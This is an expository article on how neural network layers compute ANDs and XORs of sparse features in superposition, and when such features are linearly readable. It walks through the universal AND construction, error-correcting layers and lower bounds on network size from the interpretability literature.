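# Nonlinear computation in superposition and linearly readable XOR features

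## What does it mean to read a feature linearly, and why is XOR the hard case?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much of this research assumes that a network represents each feature as its own direction in the space of the network's internal states. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog".

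Two findings complicate that picture. In theory, one layer can compute the AND of every pair of its features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Researchers have also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models and recovered the XOR of unrelated features ("in French or about a dog, but not both"), a combination for which the models have no evident use. If every such combination counts as a feature, a list of a network's features may be too long to be useful, but leaving any of them out requires a justification.

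### Neurons, features and directions

A layer of a network turns its input into a list of d numbers, called activations, where d is the layer's width. We can picture this list as a point in d-dimensional space. Each activation is the output of one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. In a ReLU neuron that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

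The kink in the ReLU is enough to compute logic. Let a and b be Boolean features, which equal 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so it is an AND gate.

The tidiest network would give every feature a neuron to itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that some neurons do match single features, but that in large language models this seems to be rare. They think of features as directions instead. If feature k has the value fₖ and the direction φₖ, a list of d numbers, then the layer's activations are the weighted sum

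h = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ,

where m is the number of features. The features themselves can be as complicated as one likes ("the text is in French" is no simple function of the letters). Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than d features must let some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement of the activations along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 0.01 in size, with either sign. Ten other active features then add an error of roughly 0.03, since their contributions partly cancel,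 and ten thousand would add an error about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparse inputs, on which at most s of the m features are active, with s much smaller than m.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained models to compress 20 features of declining importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A model with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were dense, but as the features became sparser it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

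The opposite pair is the smallest case of superposition. It stores two features in one number, h = a − b. ReLU(h) returns a, and ReLU(−h) returns b. Both results are correct unless a and b are present together, because then they cancel. This seldom happens when inputs are sparse.

The trick needs the ReLU, though, so what a layer "contains" depends on whether the decoder can be nonlinear. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that for two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are, while the ReLU decoder's failures shrink towards zero as the features become sparser.

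### Linear readouts and probes

A linear readout estimates the value of one feature as a weighted sum of a layer's activations, plus a constant. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that a typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinearity, so each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum. That neuron can use a feature directly if the feature has a good linear readout, but not if extracting it requires a more elaborate decoder.

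The readout weights need not equal the feature's own direction. Suppose φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Using φ₁ as the weights gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, which includes a large error from f₂. The weights (1, −0.75) give exactly f₁ because they are perpendicular to φ₂. When the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, each feature's direction works well enough as its readout weights.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the usual hypothesis about directions into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. According to the paper, a layer that meets both conditions can still store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons.

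The readouts of a real network aren't known in advance, so researchers train them. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to activations with known labels. To train one to detect French, for example, researchers collect the activations for a few thousand sentences, label which sentences are in French, and find the weighted sum and cut-off that best separate the two groups. They then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences held back from the fitting. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. Claims near the top require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour.

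### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) says there is no consensus on its correct formulation, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is several hypotheses under one name. The important distinction here is between the weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew this distinction in a 2024 essay written in a personal capacity, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses nearly the same terms.

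*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the strong form as the claim that one fixed matrix, multiplied by a sparse list of feature values, gives the network's representation of every possible input.

Smith then adds a second assumption, which he calls monosemanticity, that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. This does not follow from the first assumption. A network could work entirely with directions even if one of them held the counter of an internal loop. That counter would correspond to nothing in the input and make sense only to someone who already understood the loop.

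The strong form and monosemanticity together make up the strong feature hypothesis, which says that the network's entire computation decomposes into sparse features, each with its own direction and meaning. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. This matters to safety researchers because one proposed strategy is to check whether each feature is safe, which requires a catalogue that is both complete and short enough to go through.

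### Four cases on a square

Suppose a is a Boolean feature for "in French" and b is one for "mentions a dog". Plotting a horizontally and b vertically puts their four possible combinations at the corners of a square. The point (0, 0) is text with neither property, (1, 0) is French text that doesn't mention a dog, (0, 1) is non-French text that mentions a dog, and (1, 1) is text with both properties.

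A linear classifier whose only inputs are a and b is a straight line across this sheet, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. For AND, the line a + b = 3/2 separates the top right corner from the other three. For OR, the line a + b = 1/2 separates the bottom left corner from the other three.

XOR is true at the bottom-right and top-left corners of the square and false at the other two. Each pair lies at opposite ends of a diagonal, and the two diagonals cross at the centre. Any side of a line that contains both corners of a pair therefore also contains the centre. The centre cannot be on both sides, so no line separates the true corners from the false ones. Of the sixteen Boolean functions of two features, only XOR and its negation cannot be separated by a line.

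A line can still classify three of the four corners correctly. The OR line, for instance, is wrong about XOR only at (1, 1). If the four cases are equally common, a probe for XOR can therefore score 75% even when the activations contain only a and b, so only a higher score is evidence that they contain anything more.

### A verdict is not a value

A line can separate the case where both a and b are present from the other cases, so in one sense a layer that stores a and b already contains their AND. But this way of reading AND relies on applying a cut-off to a weighted sum. AND is also hard if the weighted sum itself must be close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise.

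Call the readout g. Because g is a weighted sum plus a constant, it satisfies

g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1),

whatever the weights. The true values of AND break this rule: the left side should be 0 + 1 and the right side 0 + 0. The four errors must make up the difference of 1 between them, so at least one error is 1/4 or larger. The readout (a + b)/2 − 1/4 spreads the damage evenly and is the best possible.

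| Corner (a, b) | AND | (a + b)/2 − 1/4 | Error | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

For XOR, the same rule requires 0 + 0 to equal 1 + 1. These sums differ by 2, so the error at some corner must be at least 1/2. The constant 1/2 already achieves this bound, so a weighted sum of a and b alone can't have a lower worst-case error than a constant.

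In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give two definitions that make the contrast between verdict and value precise. They regard the first as the standard meaning of "linearly represented" and propose the second as a stricter replacement. Here, h(x) denotes the activations on input x.

- A feature f is linearly separable if there are weights r such that r·h(x) is larger for every input with f = 1 than for every input with f = 0. The gap between the two groups may be as narrow as one likes.
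- A feature f has an ε-linear representation if there are weights r and a constant c such that r·h(x) + c differs from f(x) by less than ε on every allowed input.

A feature that can be read linearly to within ε is also linearly separable whenever ε is 1/2 or less, since a cut-off at 1/2 then divides the cases. The difference matters because later neurons use the number itself. If that number is correct to within ε, we can track the error through further sums and gates. A feature that is only separable gives no such guarantee, because its two groups may lie so close together that a little noise mixes them up.

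An AND gate keeps readout errors small. If a and b are each readable to within ε, a neuron that adds the two readouts, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU gives their AND to within 2ε.

Hänni and colleagues give a bad case in which activations fill a square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, with a present when the first coordinate is positive and b present when the second is. Both features are separable, but inputs on either side of a boundary can be almost identical. Any given ReLU layer sends such inputs to almost identical outputs, so no readout of the layer can give an AND close to 1 for one and close to 0 for the other. The AND can still be separable after the layer, because four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present. The example therefore doesn't support Hänni and colleagues' further claim that the AND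 is not even separable after such a layer. It does rule out an accurate value for the AND, which further computation needs.

### From AND to XOR

Since a and b are 0 or 1, adding them counts how many are present. The count agrees with XOR at three corners and overshoots at (1, 1), where it gives 2 and XOR is 0. Subtracting twice the AND repairs that corner and leaves the others alone:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

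On the sheet of paper, this adds a third dimension and lifts the top right corner one unit off the page. The four points no longer lie in a plane, so a flat cut can separate the "yes" corners from the "no" corners.

Suppose a layer makes a, b and their AND each readable to within ε. The same combination of the three readouts, a + b − 2(a AND b), then gives XOR with an error of less than ε + ε + 2ε = 4ε. If ε is 1/8 or less, a threshold of 1/2 classifies every case correctly. The layer doesn't need a neuron that computes XOR or a direction reserved for it.

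However, the AND must be computed nonlinearly. If we substitute the linear approximation (a + b)/2 − 1/4 for the AND in the identity, a and b cancel and leave only the constant 1/2, the same uninformative guess as before. The accuracy of an XOR readout therefore depends on how well the nonlinear part of the AND is computed.

By this identity, a layer that computes accurate ANDs for all pairs of its features also has readable XORs for all pairs, whether or not anything later in the network uses them. The identity also works in reverse. Because a AND b = (a + b − a XOR b)/2, an accurate XOR together with a and b yields an accurate AND. But the theory concerns values accurate to within ε, while a probe's accuracy measures how often it classifies sample sentences correctly. A probe that reads an XOR with accuracy well above 75% shows that the activations depend on a and b in some way beyond a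 sum of two directions, but not that they contain an AND accurate enough to compute with.

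## How can one layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons?

The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to give each pair (a, b) its own neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1). This is exact, but m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 features need 49,995,000 neurons. Nearly all of them would output 0 on any given input. If three features are active, for example, only the three neurons for pairs of those features have nonzero outputs.

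Hänni and colleagues found a way to share neurons among pairs of features. In the task they call universal AND, the input is m Boolean features, at most s of them active. After one ReLU layer, a linear readout must give the AND of every pair to within ε on every such input. A linear function of the two features gets within 1/4 without any neurons, so the task is only interesting for smaller errors. For fixed s and ε, they proved that a width polylogarithmic in m (some fixed power of log m) is enough, although the number of ANDs grows as m².

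### Random groups of features

We first assume that each feature has its own input coordinate, so the inputs are not yet in superposition. The construction connects each neuron to each feature independently with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has bias −1. If n of the features connected to a neuron are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(n − 1), which is 0 when n is 0 or 1 and n − 1 for larger n.

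On its own, such a neuron is a poor AND gate. With m = 10,000 and p = 0.05, it connects to about 500 features and fires when any two of them are present. Those features form about 125,000 pairs, so the neuron's output reveals very little about which pair is present.

The readout for a AND b averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both a and b. If each neuron has a 5% chance of connecting to any given feature, a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 of these. When a and b are both active, all 25 output at least 1. Two other active features can also make one of these neurons fire, but only if it connects to both of them, which has a 1 in 400 chance. Each of the 25 neurons gives false alarms for a different set of pairs, so averaging dilutes the false alarms.

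Suppose the active features are a, b and c. A neuron fires if it connects to at least two of the three, and about 72 of the 10,000 neurons do. We can now read three kinds of pair.

- Both members are active (a and b). All 25 shared neurons fire, and one or so also connects to c and outputs 2 instead of 1. The average is about 1.05, and the correct answer is 1.
- One member is active (a and some inactive feature e). A shared neuron already has one active input, so it fires if it also connects to b or c. About 2.5 connections of this kind exist among the 25 neurons, for an average of 0.10. The correct answer is 0.
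- Neither member is active. A shared neuron now has to connect to two of a, b and c by chance, and the average is only 0.007.

10,000 neurons provide nearly 50 million ANDs, with small average errors. Extra active features can only increase a neuron's output, so a reading is never below the true value.

With s active features in total, the expected reading is 1 + p(s − 2) when both members of a pair are on and p(s − 1) when one is. When neither is on, it is about p²s(s − 1)/2, provided that sp is small. *Computation in Superposition*, a short mathematical overview of the construction, derives the same pattern. The error is proportional to p in the first two cases and to p² in the last. On any given input, almost all pairs have neither member on, so most readings have the smaller error.

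Each AND can also be described as a direction. The one for a AND b is a list with a 1 for each neuron that connects to both a and b and a 0 for every other neuron. There are nearly 50 million of these directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, so the ANDs are in superposition even though the input features were not. Two pairs with no common member typically overlap by p² = 0.0025, while pairs with one common member, such as (a, b) and (a, c), overlap by about p = 0.05. These overlaps produce the 0.10 in the example. When a, b and c are active, the direction for a AND e overlaps by 0.05 with each of the directions for a AND b and a AND c.

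A layer's 10,000 numbers can hold 50 million answers because the answers are far from independent. They all follow from which three features are active, and only three of the ANDs are ever true at once. No network has to read all 50 million, either. A following layer with 10,000 neurons takes only 10,000 weighted sums, and universal AND means that any of the 50 million ANDs would be available to it.

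The layer can also be described without ANDs, as a set of 10,000 counters, one per neuron. Each counter outputs one less than the number of active features in its group, or 0 if the group has none. About five million connections specify the whole layer and so determine all 50 million readouts. The weights contain no separate part for a AND b. It seems natural to call a AND b a feature if the next layer reads it, but if nothing does, the counters are a shorter description of the same layer.

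### What sparsity pays for

The interference grows with the number of active features. The table below gives the expected readings for a pair as that number rises, with p fixed at 0.05.

| Active features in total | Both members on | One member on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 11 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

With 21 active features, a pair with one member on has the same average reading as a correct AND on a very sparse input. The gap between the first two columns stays at 0.95, so a readout could subtract the excess if every input had exactly 21 active features. But the definition allows any number up to s, and a linear readout must subtract the same constant for every input.

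We could shrink p to reduce the interference. The trouble is that the number of neurons shared by a pair is about p²d, so halving p divides it by four. At p = 0.025 the 25 shared neurons become about six. If p falls much further, some pairs share no neuron and no readout of this kind exists for them. The chance that a given pair shares none is about exp(−p²d), and there are roughly m²/2 pairs, so *Computation in Superposition* requires

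p > √(2 log m / d).

For m = d = 10,000 this gives 0.043, just below the 0.05 in the example. But p must also be well below 1/s to keep interference low, and both conditions can hold only if d is large compared with s² log m.

*Computation in Superposition* tests this construction with more realistic numbers, based on Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which extracted features from the neurons of a small language model. With 4,000 features, 500 neurons and 10 to 20 features active at once, limiting interference requires p to be well below 0.05 to 0.1, but the shared-neuron condition requires at least 0.18. With p = 0.03, only 36% of pairs share any neuron. Most of those share exactly one, so there is nothing to average, and with 15 active features the expected reading when only one member of a pair is on would already be 0.42. The construction doesn't work at this size, though such a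 layer could still compute a smaller selection of ANDs or use another arrangement of weights.

Hänni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. This matters because the construction is of little use for features that are active half the time.

### The worst pair on the worst input

The readings of 1.05, 0.10 and 0.007 are averages over the random connections. On a randomly chosen input, the 10,000-neuron layer's readings stay close to these averages. If a pair shares exactly 25 neurons and only one member is on, its reading has a standard deviation of about 0.06 around the average of 0.10. About 30,000 pairs have only one member on when three features are active. From the binomial probabilities, we should expect fewer than one of the 50 million readings to exceed 1/2 when it should be 0.

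But an ε-linear representation has to be accurate for every pair on every allowed input, and the same layer fails this requirement badly. Pairs share about 25 neurons on average, but among 50 million pairs we should expect about two that share three or fewer. Suppose a and e share exactly three neurons. Roughly 70 of the other features connect to exactly two of those three. If a is active with two such features and e is absent, the outputs of the three neurons add up to 4, and the reading is 4/3 when it should be 0.

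Ordinary pairs also have bad inputs. Of the 9,998 features outside a given pair, about ten connect to six of the pair's 25 neurons, and one or two connect to seven. If one member of the pair is active along with a feature that connects to six and another that connects to seven, the reading is 13/25 = 0.52 when it should be 0.

A moderately wider layer solves this. With p fixed, a reading goes wrong only if some third feature connects to far more than its expected share of the neurons that a pair has in common. The chance that a given feature does this falls exponentially with the number of common neurons, just as a fair coin is less likely to give 60% heads the more times it is tossed. There are only about m³/2 ways to choose a pair and a third feature, so the number of common neurons needs to grow only in proportion to log m to keep all of these errors unlikely. This is why the width contains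 logarithms.

For a million features with s = 3 and ε = 0.1, we can choose p = 1/40. When one member of a pair is on, at most two other features can be active, so the error stays within 0.1 if no third feature connects to more than 1/20 of the pair's neurons, which is twice its expected share. The other two cases are no worse. If an average pair shares 5,000 neurons, the Chernoff bound, a standard bound on binomial tails, shows that the whole layer meets this condition with probability above 99%. The layer then needs 5,000 × 40² = 8 million neurons, compared with about 500 billion if each pair had its own neuron.

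The published proof follows the same path but with much more generous margins. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, so that a pair shares about log⁴m neurons. About log⁶m/√d of these also connect to a given third feature, and about log⁸m/d connect to two given further features. This leads to an error of order s² log²m/√d when one or both members are on and s³ log⁴m/d when neither is. They then cover all the cases with a single looser bound, log⁴m/√d for fixed s, and this falls below ε once

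d is of order log⁸m / ε².

Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m is large in practice, about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ at a million features with logarithms to base 2. Taking the formula literally and dividing by ε² = 0.01 gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as the naive solution. The theorem as stated therefore shows how the width grows for very large m, but it's no use for estimating the width of a realistic layer. The direct count of 8 million neurons is still large for three active features, but it suggests that most of the excess comes from the proof rather than the task.

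The result also establishes only that a suitable network exists, since a random choice of connections succeeds with high probability. The readouts come from inspecting the weights to find which neurons a pair shares. As Shi and colleagues note, the theorem does not guarantee that training would find such weights, or that a probe fitted to a finite number of examples would find the readout. Training may well produce a different solution. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a small network learned a dense solution in which every neuron helps to compute every output.

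### When the inputs are already in superposition

So far, each feature has had its own input coordinate. A layer in a real network more likely receives activations h that already represent more features than they have dimensions. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, so that each direction can also be used to read out its feature.

Each neuron in the original construction adds up the values of a random group of features. To get roughly the same sum from h, we set the neuron's input weights to the sum of the directions of the features in its group. The bias of −1 and the averaging readout stay the same.

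The price is noise. Each direction in the group overlaps slightly with each active feature, and in d dimensions a typical overlap is about 1/√d, with a random sign. The group has about mp members and there are s active features, so the total noise in the neuron's input is about

√(s · mp / d).

In the earlier example (three active features, p = 0.05 and d = 10,000), this is about 0.39 for 10,000 features with random directions. For 100,000 features it is 1.2, larger than the difference between one active feature and two.

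Averaging over a pair's shared neurons doesn't remove this noise. If a neuron's group contains exactly one active feature, the neuron's input after the bias is 0, at the kink of the ReLU. Negative noise then has no effect, but positive noise makes the neuron fire. The false outputs are all positive and can't cancel, so the noise itself has to be small.

This means p must be at most about d/(sm), while the need for shared neurons still requires it to be at least about 1/√d. If we ignore logarithms and treat s as fixed, p can meet both limits only when m is less than about d^(3/2), or equivalently when the width d is at least about m^(2/3).

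Hänni and colleagues give two figures for the width. Their abstract has it growing as m^(2/3), in agreement with the noise count above, but their theorem on superposed inputs gives √m/ε², both up to logarithms. For a million features, these are widths of 10,000 and 1,000, before accounting for logarithms and ε. The theorem's proof sketch uses the substitution just described and leaves the smaller figure to be derived by carefully tracking error terms. It is hard to see how that substitution alone could reach √m, but the figure may still be right, because a separate theorem in the paper, about layers with random Gaussian weights, allows m to be any fixed power of d. Either way, the layer is narrower than its number of input features, so both the input features and the output ANDs are in superposition.

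A layer can also store many more features than this, even exponentially many in d. It can't then compute all their ANDs by this method, but it can compute a chosen selection. *Computation in Superposition* puts the number of ANDs on the order of the number of weights in the layer, or about d² if the input also has d dimensions. Hänni and colleagues assign a random set of neurons to each chosen pair and connect both features to that set, rather than relying on chance for the two to share neurons. The other pairs don't need to share any, so the connections can be much sparser overall.

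A feature that belongs to many of the chosen pairs would connect to a large part of the layer and interfere with everything. Hänni and colleagues handle this by dividing the list of pairs into a few balanced sublists and giving each sublist its own block of neurons. Within a block, each feature that appears in many pairs gets a separate region, and the features paired with it connect to a few neurons inside that region.

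### ANDs of more features, and functions built from them

For an AND of n features, the bias changes from −1 to −(n − 1), so a neuron fires only if at least n of its features are active. The readout averages the neurons that connect to all n. A set of n features shares about pⁿd neurons, which falls quickly as n grows. In the example with p = 0.05 and 10,000 neurons, a pair shares about 25 neurons, but a triple shares only about 1.25. The layer would need 200,000 neurons for triples to share 25 on average, and 4 million for sets of four.

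Hänni and colleagues compensate by raising p to log²m/d^(1/n). They state a width of order n/ε², up to logarithms, but their sketch doesn't seem to support this for n above 2. The interference is still about sp, so keeping it below ε with this choice of p requires d to grow as (s log²m/ε)ⁿ. For fixed n, s and ε, this is still a power of log m, which is the main claim, but the power is much larger.

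A layer with bias −1 can also provide ANDs of three features without any neurons set aside for them, as long as p is high enough for triples to share neurons. Write R(a, b) for the usual average over the neurons that connect to a and b, and R(a, b, c) for the average over those that connect to all three. *Computation in Superposition* gives the formula

a AND b AND c ≈ R(a, b) + R(a, c) + R(b, c) − R(a, b, c).

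If all three are active, the pair averages are about 1 each and the triple average is 2, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If only a and b are active, R(a, b) and R(a, b, c) are both about 1 and cancel. If at most one is active, every term is about 0. The result is again a weighted sum of neuron outputs, so a later neuron can take it directly as input.

ANDs of all sizes are enough to build any Boolean function, because every such function of n features is a sum of ANDs with suitable coefficients (where an AND of one feature is the feature itself). The majority function, which is 1 when at least two of a, b and c are present, is

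(a AND b) + (a AND c) + (b AND c) − 2(a AND b AND c).

The three-way XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present, is

a + b + c − 2[(a AND b) + (a AND c) + (b AND c)] + 4(a AND b AND c).

Every small Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of small ANDs, so if a layer makes all the small ANDs linearly readable, a linear readout can compute any such function.

The three-way XOR formula includes the single features, as does the two-way formula a + b − 2(a AND b), but the universal AND layer doesn't supply them. If only a is active, no neuron has two active inputs, so the whole layer outputs 0, as it does when nothing is active. XOR should be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no readout of this layer alone can compute it. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total that also contains the layer's input, so the single features remain readable there.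 A second block of randomly connected neurons with bias 0 could also supply them. Averaging the neurons in that block that connect to a gives the value of a plus an error of about sp, the same kind of interference as before.

The larger problem is that the errors in the terms add up. If each term is accurate to within ε, a two-way XOR is accurate to within 4ε, but the error in a three-way XOR can reach 13ε because the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 13. For an n-way XOR, this sum is (3ⁿ − 1)/2. At n = 10 it is 29,524, so guaranteeing a correct answer with a cut-off at 1/2 would require an error below about 0.00002 in each term. An AND of ten features avoids this problem because it has only one term, so whether a function is "small" enough depends on the function as well as on its number of inputs.

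Hänni and colleagues use these sums to show that one layer can reproduce a small logical circuit. Each output of a depth-L circuit of two-input gates depends on at most 2^L of the circuit's inputs. Hänni and colleagues give the layer one block of neurons for each size of AND from 2 to 2^L, and they read each output of the circuit as a sum over the blocks. The stated width is about √m for a fixed depth, but the number of blocks doubles with each additional level. For circuits more than a few gates deep, computing one level per layer would take fewer neurons, as long as the errors of one layer don't ruin the next.

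## Can such layers be chained, and what is the smallest network that suffices?

In a deep circuit, each layer must work with the inexact output of the layer before it. An AND gate can double the error of its inputs, so the error bound grows by a factor of 1,024 over ten levels of gates, and an initial error of 0.001 could grow larger than the signal.

Superposition adds a second problem. A neuron that helps compute many ANDs also picks up small readout errors from all the inactive features it connects to. With 1,000 such features and errors of about 0.01 with random signs, the total is about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, or about a third of an active feature's value. A deep network therefore has to remove errors as it computes.

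### Why separability is not enough

A layer can clean up a feature only if there is a gap between the feature's values when it is present and when it is absent, and features that are merely separable may have no such gap. Hänni and colleagues used a square to try to show that, for some pairs of merely separable features, no ReLU layer makes their AND separable. The square does not show this as given, but it does with a small change.

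Let feature a be present when the first coordinate is greater than 0, and feature b when the second is at least 0. Both are still separable. Let g be any linear readout of any ReLU layer, and suppose g is larger at every point where both features are present than at any point where at least one is missing.

- Both features are present at (t, 0) for every t > 0. Just below that point b is absent, and g approaches g(t, 0) as we move up towards it. So g(t, 0) must equal the ceiling of g over all points where a feature is missing. That ceiling is a single number, so g has the same value for every t > 0.
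- Now let t shrink to 0. Because g is continuous, g(0, 0) has this same value. But a is absent at (0, 0), so g fails to tell a point with both features from a point with only one.

The argument uses only continuity, so adding more ReLU layers doesn't help. It depends on points that lie exactly on a boundary, which would rarely occur in a real network, where the practical problem is the lack of a gap.

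### The error-correction layer

An ε-linear representation leaves a gap, which Hänni and colleagues use to put a cleaning layer after each computing layer. The cleaning layer copies the features into a new code with d positions. Each feature gets about √(d/s) random positions, with a random sign, +1 or −1, at each. The layer adds the feature's old, noisy readout at each of its positions, with the sign assigned there, then rounds the total at every position to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

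ReLU neurons can do the rounding. The function

3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

is 0 up to x = 1/3, climbs to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Four shifted or mirrored copies make a staircase from −2 to 2, so each position takes eight neurons.

Suppose there are 2 million features, 1 million positions and at most four active features. Each feature has about 500 positions, and each position is shared by about 1,000 features. Readout errors of 0.003 add up to about 0.095 at a position, and more than 99.9% of positions round correctly. Errors of 0.02 add up to 0.63, and more than half of positions round incorrectly.

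Where the rounding works, it removes the old errors, so the only errors left come from overlaps in the new code. An inactive feature shares about one of its 500 positions with the four active features, so its readout is off by about 1/500 = 0.002. The errors return to this level after every cleaning, however many layers came before.

The same sums bound the number of features the layer can clean. Each position serves about m/√(ds) features. For fixed s, each feature's error is of order 1/√d, so the total error at a position is of order √(m/d^(3/2)). This total stays below 1/3 only if m is at most of order d^(3/2), so d must be at least of order m^(2/3).

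Hänni and colleagues prove their main theorem by alternating the two kinds of layer. If a circuit has L levels of m gates each, and L is at most some fixed power of m, then a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)·s², up to logarithmic factors, can reproduce it on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep it sparse. This fraction shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. For fixed s, only about m^s inputs keep the circuit sparse, so there are no exceptions once m is large enough, and the qualification matters only when s grows with m.

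Sparsity is a stronger condition here than it was for one layer, because at most s gates may be on at each level of the circuit. A level full of NOT gates violates this condition, since most of its outputs would be 1.

The theorem also reduces the number of neurons needed only in very large networks. In the example above, cleaning 2 million features took 8 million neurons. The number of features can grow as d^(3/2), so features eventually outnumber neurons, but with the same margins that happens only at about 130 million neurons. Because of the factor s², even without logarithms, m^(2/3)·s² is smaller than m only when m exceeds s⁶, which is a million gates per level for s = 10.

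The proof is incomplete. The cleaning layer has a fairly full argument in the appendix, but the theorem about deep circuits has only a short sketch. The appendix breaks off mid-sentence at one step and contains drafting notes such as "EXPAND" and "WTS" (want to show). Shi and colleagues also describe the result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The rounding idea seems sound, and the sums above give the same exponent of 2/3, so I think an error is more likely in the logarithms or the power of s than in the exponent.

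The cleaning step probably also explains why the width in the abstract is larger than the √m of the single-layer theorem. A single layer can leave its errors in place because only a readout follows it. A layer in a chain must produce output that the next layer can clean, which requires m to be at most about d^(3/2). The abstract seems to quote the width at which the whole construction works.

A network that corrects errors should barely react to small changes in its activations. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small where such changes have little effect, and Hänni and colleagues consider these plateaus weak evidence of error correction.

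### Counting the weights

None of this rules out a smaller network that does the same job. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on network size. They consider a fixed architecture whose weights determine which task it performs. Each task is a list of m′ pairs of features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in list order.

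The proof works by counting the possible tasks. A list of one million pairs has 1,000,000! possible orders, and each order is a different function, so each needs its own setting of the weights. Weights with B bits in total have only 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million. At eight bits per weight, this is about 2.3 million weights, or roughly one 1,520 by 1,520 matrix.

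In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of n² bits, so n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n outputs from an arbitrary list.

A similar lower bound applies to networks that make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each with only one pair from the list active. (If they tested it on all pairs, a network that always output 0 could score well, because most pairs aren't on the list.) They then select orders that differ from one another on a large share of these inputs. Even if the network is wrong on 10% of them, its answers are still closer to the correct order than to any other selected order, so an observer could work out which task the weights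 were set for. For a million outputs, allowing these errors lowers the bound only from 18.5 million bits to about 14.5 million.

Storing the outputs takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. If only a few are active at once, a layer with on the order of log m′ dimensions can give each output its own nearly perpendicular direction. The gap is exponential, but the two figures measure different things. A layer that stores the outputs only has to record which ones are active on one input, which takes about 39 bits for two out of a million. The weights of a network that computes the outputs have to determine the right answer for every input, so they have to encode what each output computes.

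### A construction that nearly reaches the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons per layer, only a factor of √(log m′) above their lower bound. The network has a fixed number of layers, and its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

In the universal AND layer, each feature has a random set of neurons, and two features feed into the same neurons only where their sets overlap. Adler and Shavit instead give each AND on the list its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Both features of the pair feed into every neuron of the channel, so each neuron acts as an AND gate for the pair. The next step averages over the channel, writes the result in a new random code and uses thresholds to remove the noise. The mathematical description of these steps uses large matrices with a row or column for every feature, but Adler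 and Shavit multiply the matrices together in advance, so the finished network contains only n × n matrices.

Output channels work well when each feature appears in few ANDs. A feature that appears in thousands would feed into thousands of channels and cause false positives in all of them. The construction therefore treats a feature as heavy if it appears in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs and as light otherwise. Pairs of light features use output channels, and pairs of heavy features use a shared code for each input, as in universal AND. Mixed pairs need a further division and a gate that detects when two heavy features are active together.

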